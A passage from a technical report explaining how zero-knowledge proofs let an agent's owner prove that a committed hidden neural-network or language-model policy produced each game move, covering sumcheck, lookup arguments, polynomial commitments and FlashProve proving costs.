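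To prove the rounding, the owner supplies a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* for each value *y* and shows that *y* = 4*q* + *r*. For *y* = 2, the correct answer is *q* = 0 and *r* = 2, but the equation also allows *q* = 1 and *r* = −2, which would turn D into C. The owner must therefore prove that *r* is between 0 and 3. A finite field has no direct way to express this range, since −2 and 95 are the same element modulo 97. Usually, the owner writes *r* in binary as *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ and adds the equations *b*₀(1 − *b*₀) = 0 and *b*₁(1 − *b*₁) = 0, which force each digit to be 0 or 1. The quotient needs a range check too, because *q* = 49 and *r* = 0 also satisfy the equation modulo 97.

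The complete list of these equations is called the arithmetic circuit, and each equation is called a constraint. In a common format, every constraint sets the product of two sums equal to a third sum, so a multiplication takes one constraint. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) counts *k* + 1 constraints and *k* extra variables for checking that one *k*-bit number is at least as large as another. A 32-bit comparison therefore takes 33 constraints, and ReLU needs a comparison for every hidden value.

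### Floating-point numbers

Owners usually train and run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a few significant digits and an exponent, and rounds the result of every operation. In single precision, 2 divided by 5 gives about 0.400000006, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Processors have dedicated hardware for floating-point arithmetic, but a conventional proof circuit has to reproduce that hardware's logic bit by bit.

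DeStefano and colleagues propose constraints that need to hold only approximately. The system works with fractions and requires the two sides of each equation to differ by at most a small tolerance ε. Division *z* = *x*/*y* then takes one constraint, *y* × *z* ≈ *x*. To show that *x* is at least *y*, the prover supplies a number *t* with *t*² ≈ *x* − *y*, which exists only if the difference is not noticeably negative. ReLU, *z* = max(0, *x*), takes three constraints:

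- *s*² ≈ *z* − *x*, so *z* is at least *x*
- *t*² ≈ *z*, so *z* is at least 0
- (*z* − *x*) × *z* ≈ 0, so *z* equals one of the two

The prover commits to all its values before the verifier picks a random large prime. Both sides then translate the fractions into that prime's field and check that the squared errors sum to at most ε², which ensures that no single error exceeds ε. An honest prover has to compute more accurately than this guarantee requires, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of constraints, or up to 1,000 for a million constraints.

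This design has two drawbacks for a hidden policy. DeStefano and colleagues do not aim for zero knowledge, and the tolerance gives the owner some choice over which move to prove. The guarantee bounds the error of each operation, but errors can build up across layers. The second deal's score of 0.03 is close enough to 0 that a loose tolerance could make both C and D provable, and an owner would choose whichever it preferred.

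*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, a commit-and-prove system that keeps the policy hidden and supports double-precision floating-point numbers. ZIP checks curved functions by their relative error and adds constraints to existing lookup and range proofs to stop provers from cheating. It makes the circuits for curved functions up to a thousand times smaller. With such a system, the owner could commit to floating-point weights directly, but would still have to run the network with the precision and rounding that the proof assumes.

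### Proving a matrix multiplication

Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. A verifier could repeat it, but that would take as long as the original and would require the weights. The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about the whole product to a claim about a single number. The protocol is easiest to follow if we first assume that the verifier can see all three matrices, X, W and their product Y = XW before rounding.

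Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The protocol extends each matrix to row and column numbers that don't exist, by drawing straight lines through the entries that do. Row 3 of X, for example, is (1 − 3) times row 0 plus 3 times row 1. Writing X̃, W̃ and Ỹ for the extended matrices, the product obeys

> Ỹ(*r*, *s*) = Σₖ X̃(*r*, *k*) × W̃(*k*, *s*), where *k* takes the values 0 and 1.

All calculations below are modulo 97.

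1. The partner picks *r* = 3 and *s* = 5 at random. It mixes the four entries of Y accordingly: 8 × 16 − 10 × (−4) − 12 × 2 + 15 × 12 = 324, which is 33.
2. The same mixing turns the rows of X into (−6, 8) and the columns of W into (−22, 24). The owner has to show that (−6)(−22) + 8 × 24 is also 33. It sends the polynomial *g*(*T*) = X̃(3, *T*) × W̃(*T*, 5) = (−6 + 14*T*)(−22 + 46*T*), which simplifies to 35 + 95*T* + 62*T*².
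3. The partner checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 35 + 95 = 130, which is 33.
4. The partner picks *T* = 2 at random and finds *g*(2) = 85. It then checks that X̃(3, 2) × W̃(2, 5) = 22 × 70 = 1,540, which is also 85.

Suppose the owner claims that the entry 2 in Y is a 4, to turn the second deal's D into C. The mixture in step 1 becomes 300, which is 9 modulo 97. The honest polynomial adds up to 33, so the owner has to send a different one. Two different quadratic polynomials agree on at most 2 of the 97 possible values of *T*, so the owner gets past step 4 with a probability of at most 2/97. The chance that *r* and *s* hide the change in step 1 is similarly small. With a 254-bit prime, both chances are negligible.

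For matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, *k* has ten binary digits and the protocol takes ten rounds, each replacing one digit with a random number. The ordinary product takes about a billion multiplications, but the extra work for the proof grows only with the number of entries, about a million per matrix. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that such a prover can run a fraction of a percent slower than plain multiplication.

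In a real proof, the partner sees neither Y nor W. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning* (Fiore, 2024) describes how the proof works backwards from the network's output. At each layer, the proof turns a claim about one random mixture of the layer's outputs into claims about one random mixture of its inputs and one of its weights. It ends at the observation *x*, whose mixture the partner can compute itself. The mixtures of the weights, such as W̃(2, 5) = 70, come with a separate proof based on the commitment.

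The prover's messages can also reveal the weights. Because the partner knows X, *g*(0) and *g*(1) each give it an equation about two of the secret weights. A second proof with a different *s* would give two more equations, enough to solve for all four weights in W. *Jolt Atlas* prevents this with a technique called BlindFold. The prover sends commitments to the coefficients of *g* and proves that the hidden coefficients pass the checks. In that proof, it adds a random multiple of a random valid solution to its secret values, so the sum it reveals contains no information about them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves linear layers by sumcheck, but it doesn't add this masking or claim zero knowledge.

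### Looking up the curved functions

Language models often use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. No short sequence of additions and multiplications computes GELU exactly, so the two sides can agree on a table of inputs and rounded outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is a row of the table. If values are multiplied by 4 and rounded to whole numbers, GELU(1) = 0.84 becomes the row (4, 3), and GELU(−1) = −0.16 becomes (−4, −1).

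In one widely used lookup argument, LogUp, a random challenge first compresses each pair into a single number. A second random challenge α then tests whether

> Σᵢ 1/(α − *q*ᵢ) = Σₜ *m*ₜ/(α − *t*),

where the *q*ᵢ are the pairs the prover used, *t* runs over the rows of the table and *m*ₜ is the number of times the prover used row *t*. If a network used one row twice, that row contributes the same 2/(α − *t*) to both sides. A made-up pair adds a fraction to the left side that nothing on the right can cancel, so the sums differ for almost every α.

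A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, but one for an operation on two 64-bit numbers would have 2¹²⁸ rows. *Jolt Atlas* splits large inputs into pieces, for example eight pieces of eight bits, and combines results from small tables. ReLU suits this well because the sign bit alone determines whether to keep the number or replace it with 0.

GELU and tanh need another shortcut. Benno and colleagues divide the inputs to such functions by 4, which keeps the table to 65,536 entries, and do not correct the output afterwards. In their tests, the outputs changed by less than 55 units at a fixed-point scale of 128, or less than 0.43, which they consider acceptable for most tasks. A change of that size could easily alter a move, so an owner who uses the shortcut has to treat the altered network as the policy.

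Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, combines a lookup with a division. Suppose a policy gives C a score of 2 and D a score of 1. The prover subtracts the larger score from both and looks up e⁰ and e⁻¹, which are 256 and 94 at a scale of 256 and add up to 350. At the same scale, the probability of C is 256 × 256/350, which rounds down to 187, or about 73%. To prove the division, the prover shows that 256 × 256 = 187 × 350 + 86 and that 86 lies between 0 and 349. If a joint coin toss then gives a number from 0 to 255, the policy plays C when the number is below 187.

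Without a table, a prover can approximate e^*x* with a formula. A sum of powers up to *x*⁴ stays within 0.01 of the true value only for *x* between about −1.07 and 1. DeStefano and colleagues use a ratio of two such sums, which has the same accuracy for *x* between −8.11 and 2.84. In their system, the ratio takes no more constraints than the sum, because a division takes only one.

### Challenges from a hash function

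Sumcheck and LogUp work because the owner fixes each message before learning the next challenge. The Fiat–Shamir transform keeps this order without a live verifier by computing each challenge as a hash of the transcript so far, reduced modulo the prime.

In the example, *r* and *s* would come from a hash of the commitment *c*, the observation *x*, the moves and the owner's commitments to the hidden values. The owner would then add the coefficients 35, 95 and 62 to these inputs and hash again to get *T*. If the owner changed a coefficient to suit a particular *T*, the hash would give a different *T*. The partner would later recompute the hashes and run the same checks.

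The owner can keep changing some random part of its messages until the challenges happen to suit a false claim. This might take a few dozen attempts modulo 97, but it is infeasible with a 254-bit prime. The hash also has to cover the whole statement. If it left out *c*, for instance, the owner could look for a suitable commitment after seeing the challenges.

*Spain* instead relies on a live verifier that generates some of the mathematical parameters and keeps a secret about them. An arbitrator in a later dispute would have to trust that verifier.

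### What it costs to check the commitment

So far the proof shows that some set of weights produces the move. The owner also has to show that these are the weights committed to in *c*. If *c* is a salted SHA-256 hash, the most direct way is to recompute the hash inside the circuit.

SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so hashing a policy with a million one-byte weights takes 15,625 blocks, plus one for the salt and padding. The function rotates and combines individual bits, and each bit needs its own variable in the circuit. A typical circuit therefore uses about 26,000 constraints per block, or roughly 400 million in all. The network itself needs only about a million multiplications to process one observation. DeStefano and colleagues put the practical limit for proving on a single machine at about 2²⁹, or 537 million, constraints.

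*Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof of a small statement about a 64-kilobyte web page, with the page's SHA-256 hash recomputed in the circuit. The proof took 71 seconds and 39 gigabytes of memory with one proof system, and about 15 seconds and 19 gigabytes with another. A million-byte policy is about 15 times as large. If time and memory grow in proportion to size, checking the commitment would take between 4 and 18 minutes and between 300 and 600 gigabytes, and the owner would have to repeat this work for every move.

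Some hash functions, such as Poseidon, suit circuits better than SHA-256. Poseidon works directly on field elements, using the additions and multiplications a circuit already has, so it doesn't need to split numbers into bits. However, it is much newer than SHA-256, and cryptographers have spent far less effort trying to break it. Even with Poseidon, proofs for large networks take a lot of computing resources. Lycklama and colleagues could not finish one for GPT-2, an early language model, on a machine with 4 terabytes of memory.

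### Committing to a polynomial

A polynomial commitment avoids hashing in the circuit altogether. The owner treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. The four weights in W give

> *w*(*X*) = 3 − 2*X* − *X*² + 4*X*³.

The owner commits to *w* and can later prove its value at any *X* without revealing the coefficients. At *X* = 5, the value is 468, which is 80 modulo 97.

KZG, a widely used scheme named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, relies on a number *σ* that nobody should know. The public parameters contain encoded versions of the powers 1, *σ*, *σ*² and so on. Anyone can add these encodings or multiply them by known numbers, but nobody can decode them. The owner multiplies each encoded power by the matching weight and adds the results to get an encoding of *w*(*σ*). This single short value is the commitment, and a random salt keeps it from revealing anything about the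 weights.

If *w*(5) = 468, then *w*(*X*) − 468 is divisible by *X* − 5, and the quotient is 4*X*² + 19*X* + 93. To prove that *w*(5) = 468, the owner sends an encoding of the quotient's value at *σ*. The verifier then checks the division on the encoded values with an operation called a pairing.

KZG needs a trusted set-up because someone has to choose *σ*, produce the parameters and then destroy *σ*. If the owner secretly knew that *σ* = 10, it could calculate that *w*(10) = 3,883, which is 3 modulo 97. The weights (3, 0, 0, 0) also give 3, so they have the same commitment. The owner could then commit to one policy and prove moves from the other. *Seal, Then Sample* generated its parameters locally for its performance tests and notes that such parameters offer no security against whoever generated them.

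The standard solution is a ceremony in which many people contribute to *σ* in turn, so that *σ* stays unknown as long as at least one of them destroys their contribution. In a two-player game, the partner can contribute too, and then needs to trust only itself.

Other polynomial commitments have no such secret. For example, Pedersen commitments use random public group elements, as in the earlier hidden-price example, and an inner-product argument proves the polynomial's values. However, checking the proof takes longer as the policy grows.

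### Linking the commitment to the proof

A proof system usually makes its own internal commitments, arranged to suit its circuit, and these do not match the commitment that the owner published beforehand. Earlier systems such as LegoSNARK and Lunar add a proof that connects the two commitments, but they depend on the proof system's internal layout and on pairings. Artemis compares values of the polynomial instead:

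1. The owner commits to everything in the circuit, including its copy of the weights, and to a random number μ.
2. The verifier or the Fiat–Shamir hash supplies two challenges, α and β.
3. Inside the circuit, the owner computes ρ = μ + α × *w*(β).
4. Outside the circuit, it proves that the same combination of the committed μ and the published *w* also gives ρ.

With μ = 60, α = 7 and β = 5, the result is 60 + 7 × 80 = 620, which is 38 modulo 97. An owner who used different weights in the circuit would have a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so when the prime is large, a random β almost always reveals the difference.

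Without the random μ, every proof would reveal one value of *w*, and four proofs would be enough to calculate all four weights. The factor α stops the owner from choosing a false μ that cancels the difference between two sets of weights.

Evaluating *w* takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Starting from the highest coefficient, the circuit computes 4, then 4 × 5 − 1 = 19, then 19 × 5 − 2 = 93, then 93 × 5 + 3 = 468. For a million weights, that is about a million simple steps instead of 400 million constraints.

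Lycklama and colleagues tested six networks, from a digit recogniser with 8,000 weights to a GPT-2 model with 81 million. The table gives the total proving time as a multiple of the time when the commitment isn't checked.

| How the proof checks the commitment | All networks that finished | GPT-2 | Trusted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 in the circuit | 18–27× | out of memory | not for the hash |
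| Poseidon in the circuit | 3.2–19× | out of memory | not for the hash |
| Lunar | 1.14–1.30× | 1.15× | yes |
| LegoSNARK | 1.01–1.05× | 1.04× | yes |
| Artemis with KZG | 1.02–1.08× | 1.08× | yes |
| Artemis with inner-product arguments | 1.03–1.14× | 1.14× | no |

LegoSNARK is slightly faster than Artemis, but only Artemis also works without a trusted set-up. The 2024 version of the Artemis paper included a second construction, Apollo, which only worked with KZG commitments and needed access to the proof system's internals. The current version keeps only Artemis, whose overhead is small enough that the commitment is no longer the largest part of the computation. Verification is slower without a trusted set-up, however. For GPT-2, it took 35 seconds with inner-product arguments, which need no trusted set-up, and 11 milliseconds with KZG.

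Some other fast methods leak a value of the committed polynomial with every proof. Anthropic's FlashProve, for example, deals with this by renewing the commitment regularly. In a game, the owner could change its policy at each renewal, so it would also have to prove that the old and new commitments contain the same weights.

### Four ways to build a prover

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a survey that sorts 56 schemes by whether their main technique is sumcheck, general circuits or secure multi-party computation. Four designs matter most for a hidden policy, and some systems combine them.

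A general-circuit system such as EZKL translates the whole network into one list of constraints for an ordinary proof system. It can handle a new kind of layer without new cryptography, but it treats a matrix product like any other long calculation. Its lookup tables also have to stay small.

Layer-specific systems use a separate protocol for each kind of layer. zkCNN is designed for image networks, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves the inference of language models with private weights. A change in the architecture requires a new protocol unless the new layer can reuse an old one. For example, Fiore shows how to rearrange a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, into a matrix product. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) seeks a middle way between specialised protocols and general frameworks by combining many smaller proofs. Its proofs are at least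 three times smaller than those of specialised protocols, and proving is up to six times faster than in a general framework.

*Jolt Atlas* is built around lookups. It reads a network in the standard ONNX file format, proves matrix operations by sumcheck, and uses lookup tables for functions such as ReLU, softmax and tanh. Benno and colleagues replaced the commitment scheme of an earlier system with a relative of KZG, which gives shorter proofs but requires a trusted set-up.

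The fourth design, a hash-based interactive oracle proof, needs no secret parameters. The prover evaluates its polynomials at many more points than necessary and commits to the results with a tree of hashes. The verifier opens a few random positions and checks that the values are consistent. Different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a prover cannot confine a false value to a small part of the list. If *w* had one wrong coefficient, at least 94 of its values at the 97 possible points would change.

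Hash-based proofs are larger than pairing-based ones. In the web-page tests by Lycklama and colleagues, they took 336 to 446 kilobytes, compared with about 15. Many cryptographers expect hash-based proofs to withstand quantum computers, but the Pedersen commitment that Artemis attached to these proofs would not stay binding, because a quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms.

| Design | Matrix products | Curved functions | Trusted set-up |
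|---|---|---|---|
| General circuit | constraints | constraints and small tables | with KZG, but not with inner-product arguments |
| Layer-specific protocols | usually sumcheck | a protocol for each function | depends on the polynomial commitment |
| Lookup-centred (Jolt Atlas) | sumcheck | large tables in small pieces | yes |
| Hash-based oracle proof | constraints or sumcheck | constraints or tables | no |

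Whether a system needs a trusted set-up usually depends on its polynomial commitment, whatever method it uses for the layers. Bionetta, a general-circuit system, needs a set-up specific to the model's weights because it writes them into the circuit at that stage. Multiplying by the weights then adds no constraints to the circuit. This suits a public model better than a hidden policy, since whoever runs the set-up has to know the weights.

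The designs also divide the work differently. *zkComposer* notes that existing systems generally produce one proof for the entire model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) instead proves each component of a DeepSeek language model separately and merges the proofs recursively, so that each merged proof shows the earlier ones were valid. A recursive proof can stay the same size however many components the network has.

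### Hiding the architecture

All these designs normally hide the weights but reveal the architecture, because the verifier has to know which equations to check. In a game, the architecture can tell a rival something useful about the agent. If the network has a single threshold, the rival can search for its value, and an unusual arrangement of layers may identify the model the owner started from.

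*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) hides both the network's structure and its weights. It describes a network as a graph of basic matrix operations, and the prover commits to the whole graph. The prover then works back through the graph from the output to the inputs and weights, reducing the claim about each operation to claims about the operations that feed it. The resulting proof would reveal the graph, so the prover keeps that proof secret and publishes a second, recursive proof that the first is valid. For *M* operations on *n* × *n* matrices, the prover's work grows in proportion to *M* × *n*², while the proof's size and checking time grow only with the logarithm of *M* × *n*.

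An owner could also use ordinary tools to hide a small network's size by placing it inside a larger standard network and setting the unused weights to 0. The two-neuron policy would fit into a layer of 64 neurons, and the partner would learn only that the policy needs at most 64. The owner would then have to prove the larger network's computation for every move.

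## Benchmarks: what a proved move costs

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype system that makes zkSNARKs for language models. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. On one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, FlashProve takes 58 seconds to prove a text of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that proof costs about 5 cents, or less than 1 cent per text if the owner proves 24 texts together. That price is low enough for most business deals. The bigger problems for a cooperator are that the text's length is limited and that the other player has to see it.

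### How FlashProve proves a large model's reply

Before play, the owner encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them, which takes about 39 minutes for Maverick. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A single GPU would need nearly five years to prove that many requests. A company with 1,000 GPUs would have to renew its commitment about every 41 hours and show each time that the policy had not changed.

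The agent sends its reply immediately. Separate hardware later recomputes the text, records every matrix product, rounding step and nonlinear function, and proves that the record is correct and that the computation used the committed weights. The other player downloads about 6.5 MB once per commitment and 18.78 MB for each proof. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU. FlashProve is hash-based, so the other player doesn't have to trust anyone's secret parameters.

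*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) credits three engineering choices for the speed. One is that the prover's work depends on how many weights the model uses for each token. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In many of its layers, a router picks one of 128 blocks of weights, called experts, for each token, and one shared expert also runs. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters, and the prover records only those. It also has to prove that the router picked the right expert. Otherwise an owner could try several experts and keep the one that led to the move it wanted. The other player doesn't learn which experts ran.

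The proving time of 58 seconds per text depends largely on the model using only some of its 400 billion parameters for each token. If proving time is proportional to the number of parameters in use, a model that used all 400 billion for every token would take about 23 minutes per text.

FlashProve also saves time by starting the proof only after the reply is finished. A language model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, as it does when it reads a prompt. The prover also handles all the tokens at once, and it can prove many texts in one batch. Part of the work of checking the weights against the commitment is shared across the batch. In the main test, a batch of 24 texts took about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per text.

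These two measurements suggest that a batch takes about 51 seconds plus 7 seconds for each text. A batch of 64 would then take about 8.5 minutes, and the speed Razzaq quotes for that size implies 8.9 minutes. However, a batch that large isn't reliable on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and it raises the speed only from 111 to 123 tokens a second.

Finally, an owner needs only one H100, even though the weights take up about 232 gigabytes, enough to fill almost three. The prover keeps the weights in the host computer's memory, of which it needs about 290 gigabytes, and copies them to the GPU one segment at a time.

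The prover needs the weights, so an owner who rents a GPU or uses a proving service has to trust the provider with the hidden policy.

### How many tokens one proof covers

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve's headline speed is about 110 tokens a second. This counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the technical report, explains that each proof in the main test checked only one output token, the one directly after the prompt. The proof showed that the committed model gave this token the highest score at that position. Counting only the checked tokens, the speed was 24 in 223 seconds, or about 0.1 a second.

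The researchers also tried checking every token of the reply, and proving took no measurable extra time. They measured 39.1 reply tokens a second. If a batch again took 223 seconds, each text contained about 360 reply tokens. The extra checks probably add so little time because a model's computation at one position uses its results from all the earlier positions, so the proof has to cover those positions whether or not it checks their outputs.

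| What counts as a token | Tokens a second, batch of 24 |
|---|---|
| Every token in the window, prompt included | 110 |
| Every token of the reply | 39.1 |
| The single checked token in the main test | 0.1 |

In a game, a partner should accept only proofs that check every token after the end of the agreed observation. Suppose an agent reads the record of past deals, writes 300 tokens of reasoning and ends with C or D. If the proof checks only the last token, the reasoning counts as part of the input, and the owner can write it by hand. The owner could insert "This partner is about to cheat, so the right move is D" and let the committed model finish with D. The proof would be valid, even though the policy would have cooperated if it had written its own reasoning. A proof that checks every token takes no longer to compute, so an honest owner has no reason to refuse.

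The work needed to prove a reasoned move depends on the size of the context window and hardly at all on how much of the text in it the agent wrote. In these tests, proving a one-word answer to a long prompt took the same amount of work as proving 360 tokens of argument.

### What kind of policy FlashProve can prove

The instructions, the history and the reasoning must all fit into the window of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. If each earlier round of a repeated game takes 10 tokens, 60 rounds use 600 and leave 424 for everything else. A long contract doesn't fit. An agent with a longer history would need the committed memory described earlier, or a shorter summary that both sides accept.

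The proved model also uses integer arithmetic. The researchers converted it from a third party's published version of Maverick with 4-bit weights. As with the tiny network earlier, the owner has to play using the converted version, and this matters more for long replies. If the integer and floating-point versions disagreed on one token in 1,000, a 360-token reply from the floating-point version would have no valid proof about 30% of the time.

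FlashProve checks greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Many language models instead draw each token at random according to the scores, and some good game strategies are random too. An owner can imitate randomness by putting the result of a joint coin toss into the prompt, but the partner then sees which result led to which move and gradually learns the policy's probabilities.

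The other player can see the prompt because checking the proof requires both the input and the output. FlashProve hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the text or the architecture. Many owners build an agent by taking an existing model and writing the policy into its instructions, for example "cooperate with anyone who has kept at least 20 deals". To prove a move with FlashProve, such an owner would have to reveal the instructions, and therefore the policy. To keep the policy secret, the owner would have to train it into the weights instead. Any reasoning that the agent writes before its move is also visible, and may well include the number 20.

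### What the overhead means for a player

Constantin gives the proving overhead as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. This range comes from a comparison with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on eight H100s. According to 孙, a batch of 24 proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM's prefill for the same requests, and about 94 times at the highest load tested. Prefill is the stage in which a model reads existing text. Writing new text usually takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the true overhead is probably lower for a long reply. vLLM also ran the model in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the two calculations weren't identical.

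An overhead of 72 is a serious obstacle for a company that answers millions of cheap questions. 孙 mentions a commenter who asked who would pay for it. A player in a game can instead compare the cost of a proof with the value of cooperation. In the deal between the two firms, mutual cooperation gives each firm 2 more units of payoff than mutual defection. If a unit is worth one dollar, a proof that costs about 5 cents takes 2.4% of the gain. The proof costs more than the gain only if a unit is worth less than 2.4 cents, or 0.4 cents when the owner proves 24 texts at a time.

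Batching makes each proof cheaper but delays it. An agent that closes one deal a minute would wait 23 minutes to fill a batch of 24, then almost four more for the proofs. It could instead prove each deal separately, since one GPU can do that in 58 seconds. An agent that closes five deals a minute would need batching to keep up on one GPU. If each batch contains all the deals that arrived while the previous batch was being proved, batches settle at 10 or 11 deals and take about two minutes each. Each proof is then ready two to four minutes after the move and costs about 1 cent. One GPU can keep up with at most 6.5 deals a minute.

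The delay also creates a risk for the partner. 孙 notes that users may receive a tampered reply before the proof exposes it, and that nobody can take back leaked information. A firm that ships its goods relying on an unproved C has the same problem. If the other side's move is a promise to do something later, the firm can protect itself by waiting for the proof. If both sides act at once, only the deposit protects it, and the deadline for the proof must give an honest prover enough time. A proof made on its own takes 58 seconds to generate, 17 to check and a second or two to transfer (19 MB), which is less than a minute and a half in total. A three-minute deadline would leave some room for faults.

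### How proving got this fast

In 2022, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues produced the first proof for an image classifier at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying what language models output, gives proving times for two later systems that handle language models. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, a single run of the network over its input, for a model with 13 billion parameters. ZKTorch (2025) took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Also in 2025, Qu and colleagues presented zkGPT as an answer to earlier systems that either couldn't handle the architecture of language models or were too inefficient.

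| System | Model | What the measured proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | one forward pass | 803 s |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | one token | about 2,646 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | a forward pass over 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | a window of 1,024 tokens | 58 s alone, 223 s for 24 |

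The table isn't a fair ranking of the systems, because some figures are per token and others are per forward pass, and one pass can cover a single token or a long text. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitments for a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate multiplies both times by 2,000, but an owner commits to a model only once, however many tokens it writes. After the reply is complete, one pass over the whole text can also check all of its tokens, which is how FlashProve works. The estimate is for a prover that starts again at every token, which is unnecessary if the proof can wait until the reply is complete.

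VerInf and FlashProve proved the same model, so they are easier to compare. Per token, FlashProve is about 900 times as fast as VerInf when it proves one text at a time, and over 5,000 times as fast in batches. Some of that difference comes from the hardware, since VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, and FlashProve ran on a data-centre GPU. 孙 notes that the two tests also set up the proving task differently.

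Proof size is a better basis for comparing the designs, because it doesn't depend on how fast the machine is. VerInf's proof took up 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times as much as FlashProve's. Checking VerInf's proof took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, while checking FlashProve's took 17 seconds on 24 threads. For a game, smaller proofs and faster checking may matter more than faster proving. An owner who wants to be trusted might put up with a slow prover, but few partners would download 93.6 gigabytes and spend most of a day checking one move.

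These advances came quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* tested a checking method that runs on secure multi-party computation. For one forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model, it was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method, though its guarantees were weaker. Secure multi-party computation is itself slow for large networks, so zero-knowledge proofs were then far from practical use.

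Other groups are working on the same problem. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a modular zkSNARK for models run as remote services. In a talk covered in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen, one of ZKTorch's developers, described how such work has narrowed the gap between proving and running a model over the past two years. The workshop report concludes that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

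"Real-time" can mean producing enough proofs per hour or finishing each proof quickly. An owner can produce more proofs per hour by renting more GPUs, but to finish one proof sooner, it has to divide that proof among several GPUs or find a faster method. The shortest proving time in FlashProve's published tests is 58 seconds.

### Three budgets

The costs below assume $3 per GPU-hour and change in proportion to that price. They exclude the agent's ordinary running costs and the one-time cost of the commitment, about $2 for Maverick.

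| Move | Proving time | Cost | Data sent to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 20,000 weights | 3 s | 0.25 cents | not included |
| Large model, 1,024 tokens, proved alone | 58 s | 4.8 cents | 19 MB |
| Large model, 1,024 tokens, in a batch of 24 | 223 s for the batch | 0.8 cents | 19 MB |
| Large model, 50,000 tokens in 66 windows | 11 minutes | 56 cents | 1.2 GB |

#### A small game-playing network

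This budget uses the proving time that South and colleagues measured for their image classifier. The price in the table is probably too high for this case because it is based on an H100, which a network of this size doesn't need. A network this small could be used to decide how much to bid, whether to accept an offer, or whether a partner's record is good enough.

A three-second proof is fast enough for turn-based games that give players some time to think. In an online card game with 20 seconds per decision, the proof could arrive before the next player acts, so a false move would never enter the game. Proofs for 100 decisions would take five minutes of computing and cost 25 cents.

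The owner couldn't prove the same network's moves live in a fast video game or in automated trading. If the network made 10 moves a second for 10 minutes, proving all 6,000 moves would take five hours and cost $15. The players could settle their deposits the next day or agree to prove only a random sample of the moves.

The number of weights is not a reliable guide to the cost. In the same experiments, proving an output took about 900 times as long for a small language model as for the classifier, although the language model had only about 12 times as many weights. At the H100's price, each of its outputs would cost $2.30 to prove. FlashProve needs far less for a model with 400 billion parameters, so an owner should choose the network and the proof system together.

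#### A large model that decides within one window

A model like Maverick can read a short offer and a summary of the partner's record, reason for a few hundred tokens and choose a move. Proving the move costs 0.8 to 4.8 cents and takes one to four minutes, which is slow for a card game but quick for trade. In the deal between the two firms, the goods would probably take days to arrive, so neither would care whether its deposit came back after one minute or four.

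Whether batching is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a deal gains each firm $50, a 4-cent difference in cost is irrelevant, and the owner should prove each move immediately so that the partner can rely on it sooner. If two agents trade small pieces of data and each gains 2 cents from cooperating, proving a move on its own would cost more than twice that gain. Proving it in a batch of 24 would leave each agent with 1.2 cents.

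Checking a proof takes the partner 21 seconds on one processor thread, which is much cheaper than 58 seconds on an H100. Using 24 threads for a single proof saves only 4 seconds, so a partner with many proofs can check them faster by giving each its own thread.

Visibility is a limited problem in a negotiation because most of the text consists of messages the two sides have already sent each other. The secret rule is in the weights, which the proof hides. But the agent can't take its owner's private costs into account unless the owner is willing to show them to the partner. It should also keep its reasoning short or leave it out, since the partner can learn something about the rule from every sentence.

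#### An agent that reasons for 50,000 tokens

Agents that plan, call other software and check their own work often write tens of thousands of tokens before they act. In its current form, FlashProve can't prove a move that comes after 50,000 tokens, because the last token depends on all of them and FlashProve's window holds only 1,024.

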